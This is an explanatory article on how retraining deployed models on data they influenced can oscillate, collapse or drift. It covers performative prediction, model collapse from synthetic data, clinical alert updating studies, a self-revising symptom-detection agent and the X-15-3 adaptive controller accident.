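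Retraining may never settle if any one of the conditions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a straight-line loss instead of a bowl-shaped one, in which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A straight or flat-bottomed loss has no curvature to hold the best model in place, so a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end of its range. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least a half and 1 whenever it is lower, so no prediction is stable and retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

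In one simulation, a lender used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict default from ten features. The data were the financial records of 18,357 people from a public dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. After each retraining, simulated applicants altered three features to look safer: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they held. A feature with weight $\theta_j$ moved from $x_j$ to $x_j - \varepsilon\theta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change, while the applicant's actual chance of repaying stayed the same. The model converged within a few rounds for small $\varepsilon$ but not for large $\varepsilon$. In a version with only two features, it swung back and forth.

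With the settings of this simulation, $\gamma/\beta$ is at most about 0.027, and only one of the values of $\varepsilon$ tested for full retraining, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. A gentler method takes one small step towards the best fit in each round. It converged for the small values of $\varepsilon$, even though none of the tested values met the condition for that method. Failing the condition is therefore weak evidence that a real system is unstable. The simulation also doesn't show how strongly real applicants respond, because a formula generated the responses. *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users* studies a related loop, in which people rejected by a model change their features to meet its criteria while competing for limited places.

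With a finite number of records, Perdomo and colleagues can guarantee only that the model ends up near the stable one, and the number of records this guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of features. Fewer records might be enough in practice, but the guarantee is of little use to a hospital with dozens of measurements per patient and a few hundred patients a week.

### Strong feedback and the price of calming it

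What can an operator do if the loop gain is above 1? Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that a common addition to the loss is enough in a broad class of cases. Hardt splits the expected outcome into a part that does not depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal, and a part that is proportional to the model's own prediction. For the bank these are 10 and $s\theta_t$. Adding a penalty $\delta\theta^2$ to the squared error, which favours smaller predictions, changes the update to

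$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{10 + s\,\theta_t}{1+\delta}.$$

The loop gain is now $s/(1+\delta)$, so a large enough penalty brings it below 1, however strong the feedback is. With $s = 1.2$ and $\delta = 1$, the gain is 0.6, and the prediction settles at 12.5.

At that prediction, however, 25 loans in 100 default, so the bank's stable model predicts only half as many defaults as occur. Hardt gives a formula for converting the penalised answer back to the fixed point of the original loop, but with $s = 1.2$ that fixed point is −50 defaults, so the formula doesn't help this bank. This underprediction matters much less where only the order of the predictions matters, as in Hardt's example of a platform that ranks videos by predicted watching time, because halving every score doesn't change the ranking.

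Even the ranking can go wrong if predictions affect some people more than others. For example, two groups of borrowers may have the same underlying default rate of 10 in 100. If $s$ is 0.5 for one group and 0 for the other, the stable predictions are 20 and 10. A penalty of $\delta = 1$ lowers them to 6.7 and 5, which are closer together, but the first group is still ranked as riskier. Hardt notes that when the strength of the feedback varies in this way, the stable answer need not align with the signal.

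Hardt's analysis also provides a way to measure the feedback. Without a penalty, the ratio of one change in the prediction to the previous change is exactly $s$. For the bank with $s = 0.5$, the first three predictions give $(17.5-15)/(15-10) = 0.5$. For the bank with $s = 1.2$, they give $14.4/12 = 1.2$, so two retrainings are enough to detect a runaway while the prediction is still at 36. The method requires enough data that chance hardly matters, and conditions that otherwise stay constant. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback if the signal or people's reactions change between rounds. Since banks and hospitals rarely see two identical periods, their records would probably give only a rough estimate, but even that could help distinguish a gain of 0.5 from one of 1.2.

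### Models trained on the output of earlier models

A generative model, which produces text or images, can affect its future training data more directly, because its own output can become part of that data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the degradation that can follow over successive generations of models. At first a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. Later it may produce a narrow range of outputs that bears little resemblance to the original data.

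A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, is enough to produce the effect. Draw 100 samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 samples from the new one, and continue. If each fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, the estimate comes out slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/100$ in every generation, so after 100 generations

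$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

and about 37% of it is left.

Correcting this bias does not prevent the collapse. The usual correction divides by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. The factor averages 1, but its logarithm averages slightly below 0, and that average logarithm determines the long-run outcome, as it did for a loop gain that varies between updates. In a typical run, about 36% of the variance remains after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at its starting value.

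Rare cases disappear even sooner. If a condition affects 1 patient in 1,000, a set of 500 generated records has a 61% chance of containing no cases. A model fitted exactly to that set gives the condition a probability of zero, and its successors cannot recover the condition from generated data alone.

Errors here accumulate more than they are amplified. The mean of the fitted distribution carries over from one generation to the next with a loop gain of 1, and each generation adds a new sampling error, much as the Patriot's clock error grew. The collapsed state is stable, because if a model always produces the same output, a successor trained on that output will do the same. Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides sampling: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may miss the best fit.

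The paper's language-model experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and a collection of text from Wikipedia. Models were scored by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained on text that their predecessors had generated. When none of the original text was kept, the models lost some performance, which the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When a random 10% of the original text was mixed in at each generation, the loss was minor. Later models produced more of the text that the first model considered likely, and also some that it would never have produced. The models still learned part of the task in both settings, so the result is less dramatic than the word "collapse" suggests.

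### What keeping the old data changes

In the main theorem and the harsher of the two experiments, each generation's data replaced the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that developers more often add new data to old, and compared the two practices. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They then trained each later model either only on the stories its predecessor had generated, or on those plus all earlier stories, including the originals. For models of every size, test error rose when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

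The accumulating models also had more data to learn from, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether quantity alone explained the result. They trained some models on equally large sets of only new synthetic stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

The mathematics for linear models shows why. Let the first model have a squared error of $V$ because its sample is finite. If each later model $w_i$ learns only from its predecessor's output, it inherits the earlier error and adds a fresh one of the same size,

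$$w_i = w_{i-1} + e_i,$$

and after $n$ generations the squared error is $nV$. If all data stay in the pool, the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of it, so

$$w_i = w_{i-1} + \frac{e_i}{i}, \qquad \text{squared error} = V\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,V.$$

The table shows this simplest version, in which every batch has the same inputs, over 100 generations. In the last row, the model always learns from a dataset of the original size, one tenth of which is newly collected real data.

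| Training data | Share of earlier error carried over | Squared error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 100% | $100V$ |
| Latest output only, in ever larger sets | 100% | $5.2V$ |
| All data so far | 100% | $1.6V$ |
| 90% latest output, 10% new real data | 90% | $5.3V$ |

Accumulation gives the smallest error here. It works because later mistakes have less and less weight, but an error already in the pool stays there in full. New real data, by contrast, remove earlier errors because they pull every generation back towards the truth. In Hardt's version for language models, which assumes unlimited samples, each round multiplies the distance from the real distribution by the synthetic share of the data. If that share is 90%, an error halves in about seven rounds.

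If developers keep all earlier data and one tenth of each new batch is real, the error shrinks slowly. Hardt's result is that the error after $t$ rounds falls in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already gone by. A large pool of old records protects the model from one bad batch, but it also slows the model's adjustment when the world changes. A sepsis alert that kept ten years of records might resist a week of mislabelled patients and then take years to adjust to a new definition of the disease.

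Accumulating data also gave less complete protection in one of the experiments. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that generates the shapes of molecules and one that generates faces. With accumulation, error stayed roughly constant over eight rounds for molecules but kept rising for faces, although far more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The researchers mention that another team, with a different design and a much smaller dataset, saw quick deterioration even with accumulation, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

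### The dispute since 2024

The disagreement is partly about how to define collapse. Shumailov and colleagues count the loss of rare cases as early collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theory, reserve the term for error that grows without limit. A medical text generator that stopped covering rare diseases in its first few generations and then got no worse would have collapsed by the first definition but not by the second, and hospitals would have good reason to prefer the first.

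Later theory has largely confirmed both basic results. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in linear regression the error diverges with probability one when new data replace old, and that the expected error stays bounded when data accumulate. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds a threshold for the ratio of human to synthetic data, above which training stays within a bounded region. This is a weaker guarantee than reaching the right answer, so its usefulness depends on the size of the region.

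Researchers agree less about the effect of small amounts of synthetic data. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable on purely synthetic data and states that even a small proportion can induce it. Bohacek and Farid, in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, report a similar effect in image generators retrained on even small amounts of their own output. The models produced highly distorted images, including for prompts not used in the retraining, and struggled to recover even after further training on real images alone. Hardt's formula instead predicts fast recovery when the synthetic share is small. But the formula assumes that every retraining finds the best possible fit to the data, whereas a large image model starts from its current parameters and may not reach that fit. The difficulty of recovery seems the most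 worrying of these findings for systems that update in use, because it would make rollback safer than trying to repair the damage through further training.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) shows that a system with bounded error can still give the wrong answer when it ranks variables by how much they matter to an outcome, for example to choose which blood tests are worth running. As synthetic data accumulate, the ranking may pass a tipping point and end up wrong. Keeping a fixed fraction of real data avoids this. The result is a good reason not to treat accumulation as a complete solution, although it concerns a mathematical model and not a deployed one.

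When users select the outputs they prefer, retraining converges towards whatever maximises those preferences, according to a 2024 result by Ferbach and colleagues that Wei and Zhang cite in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*. A medical assistant retrained this way might come to favour reassuring answers over correct ones. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a more hopeful model, in which successive learners trained on generated data stabilise on a well-structured dataset instead of degrading. It notes that the theory still has to be extended to nonlinear networks. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?* examines models that learn from one another.

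### Failure when everyone has the same aim

The bank and its customers want different things. Retraining might go better when the AI and its users have the same incentives, a case that *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues) studies with a simplified mathematical model. In this model, users adapt their behaviour to the system and communicate through prompts, which only partly reveal what they want. The developer retrains "greedily", choosing whatever looks best on the data so far without trying alternatives to learn about them.

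They find that in every version of the problem, the system has a positive probability of settling on an outcome worse than the best equilibrium, meaning the best arrangement in which neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone. In some versions, it can also converge to an outcome strictly worse than the one it started from, so the users would have been better off with a locked model.

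In a hypothetical case of greedy retraining, doctors ask an assistant about drug interactions, get a few poor answers by chance, and stop asking. The next version learns from records with almost no such questions, so it does not improve on them and the doctors have no reason to return, even though everyone involved wants better answers. *NOVA* (2026), which models how AI might discover new knowledge, reaches the related conclusion that retraining with no fixed reference can permanently stop a system from producing something it could have produced at the start, and that retraining anchored to a permanent base distribution keeps the distortion within limits.

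In both failures in the model by Banihashem and colleagues, the system converges. Successive versions may barely differ, so a monitor that only checks whether the system is still changing would miss the failures. The first failure can always happen in the model, but its probability may be tiny and the outcome only slightly worse.

### Assumptions that deployed systems break

Deployed systems break several of the assumptions behind these results, which can make problems more or less likely depending on the assumption. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires a strongly convex loss. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem gives no guarantee for most modern systems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) redefines the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This makes sense because two networks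 with very different parameters can behave identically. A system without the guarantee can still be stable, but it may have several stable models, and the one that retraining reaches may then depend on chance events early on.

The theorem also assumes full retraining, whereas many systems take a small step towards the best fit each time. If the bank moves its prediction only a fraction $h$ of the way, its loop gain becomes

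$$k = 1 - h(1-s).$$

Smaller updates can stop overshooting, but they only slow runaway growth. With $s = -1.5$, full retraining has a gain of −1.5, so the error swings back and forth by growing amounts. Moving halfway gives a gain of −0.25, and the swings soon die out. With $s = 1.2$, the gain is $1 + 0.2h$, which is above 1 for any positive $h$. Steps of one tenth lengthen the error's doubling time from about 4 updates to 35, but the error still grows.

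Outside data (records that the system has not influenced) make a feedback loop more stable. If only half of the bank's training records come from its own loans and the rest come from lenders that do not use the model, the gain for $s = 1.2$ falls to 0.6. The prediction then settles at 25 defaults per 100 loans, but the bank sees 40. A text generator is meant to reproduce human writing, so adding more of it to the training data improves both stability and accuracy. But when a predictor changes what it predicts, outside records leave out those changes, so training on them stabilises the predictor by making it ignore its own effects.

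Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the data respond to a new model at once, and always in the same way. Variation in the response over time is often harmless. Hardt shows that if the gain always stays below some limit smaller than 1, the effects of old errors fade even if the response never settles. Delay can be more harmful. The bank that stopped its overshoot by moving halfway ($s = -1.5$, $h = 0.5$) stays stable if its loan records reflect the prediction from one or two updates ago, but at a delay of three updates the swings grow again. Delay is only dangerous in this loop when feedback is strong. If $s$ lies between −1 and 1 and the bank never moves more than the whole way, no delay can make the loop unstable.

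## What studies of updated clinical models have found

The sepsis alert is meant to prevent the outcome it learns from. If it flags a patient in time and the treatment works, the record combines alarming readings with the label "no sepsis". The next version learns that such readings are less dangerous than they are. A higher prediction leads to a lower recorded outcome, so the loop gain is negative and the likely problem is overshooting.

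### An alert that switches itself off

Suppose every week 100 patients arrive on the ward with the same worrying readings. Early treatment lowers the share who develop sepsis from 50% to 20%. The alert fires when it estimates the risk at above 30%, and nurses treat these patients early whenever it fires and never otherwise. The first version was trained on records made before the alert existed, so it estimates their risk at 50%.

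If each Sunday's refit uses only the past week's records, the alert fires in the first week, 20 patients develop sepsis, and the refit lowers the estimate to 20%. In the second week the alert is silent, 50 patients develop sepsis, and the estimate returns to 50%, so the alert fires again in the third week. The estimate alternates forever because any estimate above 30% leads to a recorded rate of 20%, and any lower estimate leads to a rate of 50%.

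If the refit uses all past records, starting with one week of old ones, the estimates are 50%, 35%, 30%, 35%, 32% and 30%. The swings shrink and the estimate approaches 30%, but the alert is still silent one week in three. If $f$ is the share of silent weeks, the long-run average satisfies

$$0.5f + 0.2(1-f) = 0.3, \qquad f = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The estimate settles near 30% only because that is the alert's threshold, and with a threshold of 40% it would settle near 40%. No patient, treated or untreated, actually has a 30% risk. Starting with more old records only delays the problem. With 50 weeks of them, the alert would fire for 100 weeks before it first stopped.

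| Arrangement | Weeks in which the alert is silent | Average sepsis cases per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Locked after the first fit | none | 20 |
| Refitted on last week's records | one in two | 35 |
| Refitted on all past records | one in three | 30 |

The locked alert does best here because the example leaves out drift, which is the main reason to update at all.

Treatment also makes a good alert look less accurate. Sepsis would have followed half of its warnings if nobody had acted on them. Once nurses act, sepsis follows only a fifth, although the alert has not changed. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) points out that this bias grows as a model gets better at improving outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) likewise finds that a model may be helping patients when it becomes worse at distinguishing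 those at higher risk from those at lower risk, and that a model can do harm while its measured accuracy holds steady. A hospital that retrains a model because its scores have dropped may therefore be responding to a drop caused by successful treatment.

### Simulations in which treatment removes the label

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this loop in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records of 130,000 patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their main example was a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. They divided the Boston records, which run from 2008 to 2019, into ten equal periods and trained the model on the first. In the next period, they changed a set share of the labels from death to survival for patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted,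 as if the warning had saved them. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

The study's measures of the damage included the AUC and specificity. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Specificity is the share of survivors whom the model does not flag. With only 5% of the correct predictions altered, the AUC after one retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model whose predictions had no effect. Specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, so the model raised false alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56.

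The loss was smaller when averaged over all the retrainings, with specificity at 0.48 instead of 0.60. Specificity was 0.41 when half of the correct predictions were altered. Performance mostly stabilised after two or three retrainings, so it seems to have dropped to a worse level, with no sign that the error kept growing.

After every retraining, Vaid and colleagues reset the threshold so that the model would catch 90% of deaths. If a model has learned to underestimate risk, this reset lowers the threshold, which produces more false alarms. Without the reset, the same underestimation would lead to missed patients, as in the sepsis example. Even with the reset, the share of deaths caught and the share of false alarms both fluctuated widely on the next period's patients.

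The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change to the labels. The simulation also included some neglect, which may have contributed. In it, 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died, as if staff had stopped watching them. Survivors far outnumber deaths, so this could alter about as many labels as the 5% of saved patients. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does damage even without neglect. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that, in the version published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, specificity fell by 9 to 39% after retraining.

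Even a locked model can distort the records used by a different model. In another simulation, Vaid and colleagues used a model that predicts acute kidney injury. Of 1,074 deaths in the records, 404 were linked to this injury. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings prevented the injury, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the data. A new model for predicting death then had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63, although no earlier version of it had been in use. A hospital that audits each model separately would probably miss this effect.

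### Simulations in which false alarms come true

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, considered a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. The doctors believe it and switch from treatment to palliative care. The patient dies, so the prediction looks correct in the record. Because a higher predicted risk makes a recorded death more likely, the loop gain is positive and the model's error can keep growing.

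One study simulated repeated updates to a model that predicts death, using 31,269 intensive-care stays from Beth Israel Deaconess in which about 10% of the patients died. The model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it flagged a fifth of the patients who would have survived. When the simulated doctors trusted it completely, every false alarm was recorded as a death in the data for the next update, and the false positive rate rose with each update.

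In one test the AUC stayed level while the model's boundary between "will die" and "will survive" moved further and further into the group of survivors. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, so a team that watched only the AUC would not have noticed the problem. Adam and colleagues reset the threshold at each update to give 20% false positives, but they had to use the recorded labels, which the model had already corrupted.

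Another test compared three versions of one kind of model across the years covered by the records. The version that learned from clean labels every year did best, followed by a locked version that had seen only the first two years. The version that learned from corrupted labels did worst. A hospital cannot tell from the labels alone whether its updates resemble the best version or the worst.

Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and the results do describe an extreme case. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway, and the model would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. If all 180 then died, the death rate would nearly triple, and staff would surely notice within a few updates. The mechanism is plausible at a much lower rate, but the simulation is weak evidence of how fast a real model would deteriorate.

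Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied the same loop with neural networks of different sizes and added data on incomes and credit risk. They deliberately left out cases where a correct warning prevents a death, so their results do not carry over to the sepsis alert. In all but one comparison, they again assumed that every false alarm comes true.

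Large networks deteriorated faster than simple models when the initial false positive rate was 20%, because they are better at fitting wrong labels. At 10%, model size made no clear difference. On the hospital data, the threshold with the highest initial F1 score (higher is better) gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 score reduced this to 9% and gave better performance on average after 2002, the fourth year of updates.

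The effect of more frequent updates depended on how much old data the model kept. On the income data, Adam and colleagues updated the model with the same total number of records in batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,500. Batch size made no significant difference when the model kept all its old data, but frequent updates did more damage when it learned only from a sliding window of recent records. Their 2020 study found something similar for hospital data, where refitting on the past year alone was among the worst methods and keeping the original training data was among the best. With clean labels the ranking can reverse, because recent records help a model adjust to drift.

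Finding the corrupted labels afterwards is hard. Adam and colleagues tried three methods for identifying them, and on the credit data none did better than chance. The most effective remedy in both studies was to update the model without any of the patients it had flagged. Adam and colleagues also point out that a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a new model without showing its predictions to staff, can't reveal this loop, because predictions that staff never see don't change the labels.

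### A system that rewrites its own instructions

Updates can also swing back and forth even when the labels are correct and never change. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, tested Pythia, a program that looks for symptoms in doctors' notes. Pythia uses Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model whose parameters stay fixed. Updates change only the prompt, the written instruction for what the model should look for.

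Cagan and colleagues gave Pythia 200 notes with clinicians' labels to learn from and kept another 200 to check the result. They started with just the name of the symptom as the prompt and ran seven rounds. In each round, the model used the notes to classify which patients had the symptom. Pythia then had the same model explain its mistakes and write a new prompt, with broader criteria if it had missed too many cases or narrower criteria if it had raised too many false alarms.

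The rarest symptom, appearing in 3% of the notes, was brain fog, the trouble with memory and concentration that some people have after Covid. Sensitivity, the share of true cases the system finds, swung between 1 and 0, and was 0 in the third and sixth rounds. Accuracy in those rounds was still 95 to 97%, because a program that answers "no" to every note is right 97% of the time.

Three per cent of 200 notes is only 6 notes, so the most striking result rests on about six patients, and each note moves sensitivity by 17 percentage points. This helps to explain the large swings, since a small change in wording could make the model detect or miss all six cases at once.

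The table gives the F1 scores on the notes kept for checking. The last column shows the best score from the seven rounds, which the researchers could identify only afterwards.

| Symptom | Share of notes | Round 1 | Round 7 | With a guiding agent | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.44 (round 2) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 (round 1) |
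| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.76 (round 6) |

Cagan and colleagues state that the damage was worse for rarer symptoms. The table only partly supports this, because sensitivity fell far more for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, than for chest pain. Sensitivity for shortness of breath fell from 0.76 to 0.41 in the last round alone, so the result of comparing the first and last rounds depends heavily on where the experiment stops. Cagan and colleagues also describe the swings as growing, which is hard to establish from seven rounds when sensitivity must stay between 0 and 1.

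The researchers first tried to fix this with a guiding agent, which monitored the scores and directed the system to try another approach whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, this raised the score on the notes Pythia was learning from to 0.47, but the score on the other notes fell to zero because the system had fitted the peculiarities of a handful of cases. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary by the research group behind the paper, claims that the guiding agent intensified the swings. The paper itself reports smaller swings on the learning notes and worse overfitting, so the summary overstates the case against intervening.

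A selector agent prevented the collapse by letting all seven rounds finish and then choosing the version with the best score on the learning notes. The version it chose for brain fog scored 0.25, well above the 0.058 of a word list that experts had compiled. But the agent chose round 1 for all three symptoms, discarding six rounds of self-improvement, including a second round that was much better for brain fog. This is good evidence for keeping old versions, but weaker evidence that a selector can recognise a useful update.

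Choosing the best version afterwards also requires that the bad versions do no harm in the meantime. This is easy to ensure when the system runs on stored notes. But if Pythia had been screening patients while it revised itself, its third and sixth versions would have missed every case of brain fog before the selector could reject them.

### Evidence from hospitals

The closest thing to evidence from deployment is a study of CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration among patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model was safe to retrain. They followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveyed the clinicians and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30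 and disagreed with 34.

Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions. The assumption closest to CHARTwatch was that 10% of correct warnings prevented the outcome. They concluded that each retraining would change the AUC by less than 2%, but that the changes would add up. A model that lost 1% at each of ten retrainings could pass every comparison with the preceding version and still end up about 10% worse.

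This result is much milder than that of Vaid and colleagues, who found a 9.5% drop in AUC after one retraining with an even lower rate of prevented deaths. But the losses in their simulation soon levelled off, whereas those for CHARTwatch accumulated. The two simulations used different patients, outcomes and assumptions, so it is unclear which pattern a given hospital should expect. In the CHARTwatch simulation, only the alerts and the clinicians' responses came from real use.

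Retraining can also improve a model's predictions. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) describes a simulation on real records that covered several years and major disruptions. A model refitted every week had a Brier score (the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.113, compared with 0.123 for a locked model. The weekly model's probabilities also matched the observed admission rates more closely. But because this was a simulation, the predictions could not affect which children were admitted, so the study shows that frequent updates can be stable and useful when no feedback loop corrupts the labels.

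None of these studies documents a patient harmed by a clinical model that kept learning in use, but they could hardly have done so because all the retraining used stored records. Hospitals have also had few opportunities to observe such harm. Medical AI devices are generally locked, and the systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025) suggests that many models in clinical use have no updating strategy. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence of safety.

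Poor performance in deployed models is well documented, but it is not by itself evidence of instability. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that hundreds of American hospitals have used. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

### Ways to weaken the loop, and what they cost

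Clinicians often override alerts, which weakens the feedback loop and makes an alert more stable by making it less useful. In the sepsis example, suppose that nurses act on a share $c$ of the warnings. The recorded rate of sepsis while the alert is on is then $50 - 30c$ per cent. As long as $c$ is below two-thirds, this rate stays above the threshold of 30 per cent, so even the alert that refits on last week's records never switches off. But more than 30 patients in 100 then develop sepsis, compared with 20 if the nurses had acted on every warning.

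Overriding the model would be more attractive if clinicians could identify its false alarms. Adam and colleagues found in 2020 that false positives rose more slowly when clinicians only partly trusted the model. They also simulated clinicians whose trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. This helped with one kind of model but not with another, whose measured error rate was lower than its true rate. Clinicians need a reliable measure of a model's errors to judge when to distrust it, and the feedback loop makes that measure unreliable.

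A hospital could instead record which patients received treatment and adjust for it. With those records, the sepsis alert could learn that the risk is 50% without treatment and 20% with it, and base its warnings on the risk without treatment. But once nurses treat every flagged patient, the hospital gets no new data on what happens to such patients without treatment. The 50% estimate then rests on old records and becomes outdated, as a locked model does. Adjustment works best when staff treat some patients but not other similar ones, and record why.

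Simpler versions of this idea also have problems. When Vaid and colleagues gave the model data on which patients had been affected by an earlier prediction, it relied too heavily on that information and did worse on later patients. Leaving those patients out made deaths, which were already rare, even rarer in the data. These remedies mostly restored one measure of how well the model identified deaths, but not its specificity. Vaid and colleagues warn that hospitals would need to stop using their models until they had software to track which predictions staff act on.

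Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule, which removes patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, because the alert may have prevented one. They found that this may reduce the damage. In the sepsis example, though, the rule would remove the 80 treated patients who stayed well and keep the 20 who did not, so the recorded risk for that week would be 100%. A real model also learns from many other patients, which would dilute the error, but the rule still pushes risk estimates upwards.

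Randomised hold-outs break the loop most directly. The hospital withholds the alert for a few randomly chosen patients and estimates the untreated risk from their outcomes. If it did this for 10 of the 100 patients each week, about 5 of those 10 would develop sepsis instead of 2. The total would be 23 cases a week, more than the 20 with a locked alert but well below the 30 or 35 with naive refitting.

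Ten patients a week are too few to learn from quickly. Even if the true risk stays at 50%, there is a 17% chance that three or fewer of the ten develop sepsis. An alert refitted on that week's hold-outs alone would then switch itself off. Pooling ten weeks of hold-outs makes this mistake very unlikely, but it delays the response to a real change in the disease or the patients.

Permanent hold-outs also have ethical drawbacks, which are harder to measure. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* compares such hold-outs to a randomised trial that never ends. Once an alert has become part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk or deprive them of a fair share of attention. Adam and colleagues suggested in 2022 that clinicians instead give their own judgement before and after seeing the prediction, for a random sample of patients, and that patients whose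 predictions seem unreliable be left out of the update. This method withholds nothing, but it takes up clinicians' time and measures only whether the model changed their minds, not what would have happened to the patient without it.

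## When the learning rule itself breaks down

The clinical updates went wrong mostly because treatment had altered the labels. A system can also fail with roughly correct measurements if its learning rule makes errors grow. Engineers encountered this problem decades ago in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own settings while it operates.

An autopilot compares what an aircraft is doing with what the pilot wants, and moves the control surfaces to close the gap. Its gain is how far it moves them for a gap of a given size. In thin air the surfaces have little to push against and the autopilot needs a high gain, but the same gain lower down makes it overcorrect. An adaptive controller changes the gain in flight. (The loop gain of the whole arrangement also depends on how strongly the aircraft responds.)

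### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew about 200 times between 1959 and 1968. Of the three built, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised its gain until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it whenever the oscillation exceeded a preset size. This kept the aircraft close to the point where small oscillations neither grow nor die out, which gave the quickest response but left very little margin before instability.

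The controller worked well for most of its 65 flights. Its designers didn't need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and during re-entry it damped oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two aircraft. But sharp pilot commands or electrical noise could drive the gain too low. The gain could also stay too high after rising to its maximum at high altitude. Slack in the mechanical linkage sometimes delayed its fall during descent, because the controller could not detect an oscillation until the movement exceeded the slack.

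The accident happened on 15 November 1967. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr, a B-52 bomber released the aircraft at 10:30:07, at an altitude of about 14 km, with Major Michael Adams at the controls. One minute later, at about 27 km, the motor of a scientific probe on the right wingtip began to spark, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments, and soon afterwards that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers, which suppress unwanted motion.

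During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, Adams banked too far, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. The aircraft reached its highest point, about 80 km, at around 10:32:51. Adams then took direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for its control surfaces. He had switched his main attitude instrument to a mode that pilots rarely used, and seems to have responded to it as though it were in its usual mode. At 10:33:25 ground control told him he was in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later he reported a spin.

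The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, swinging the control surfaces back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them, at 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams was killed.

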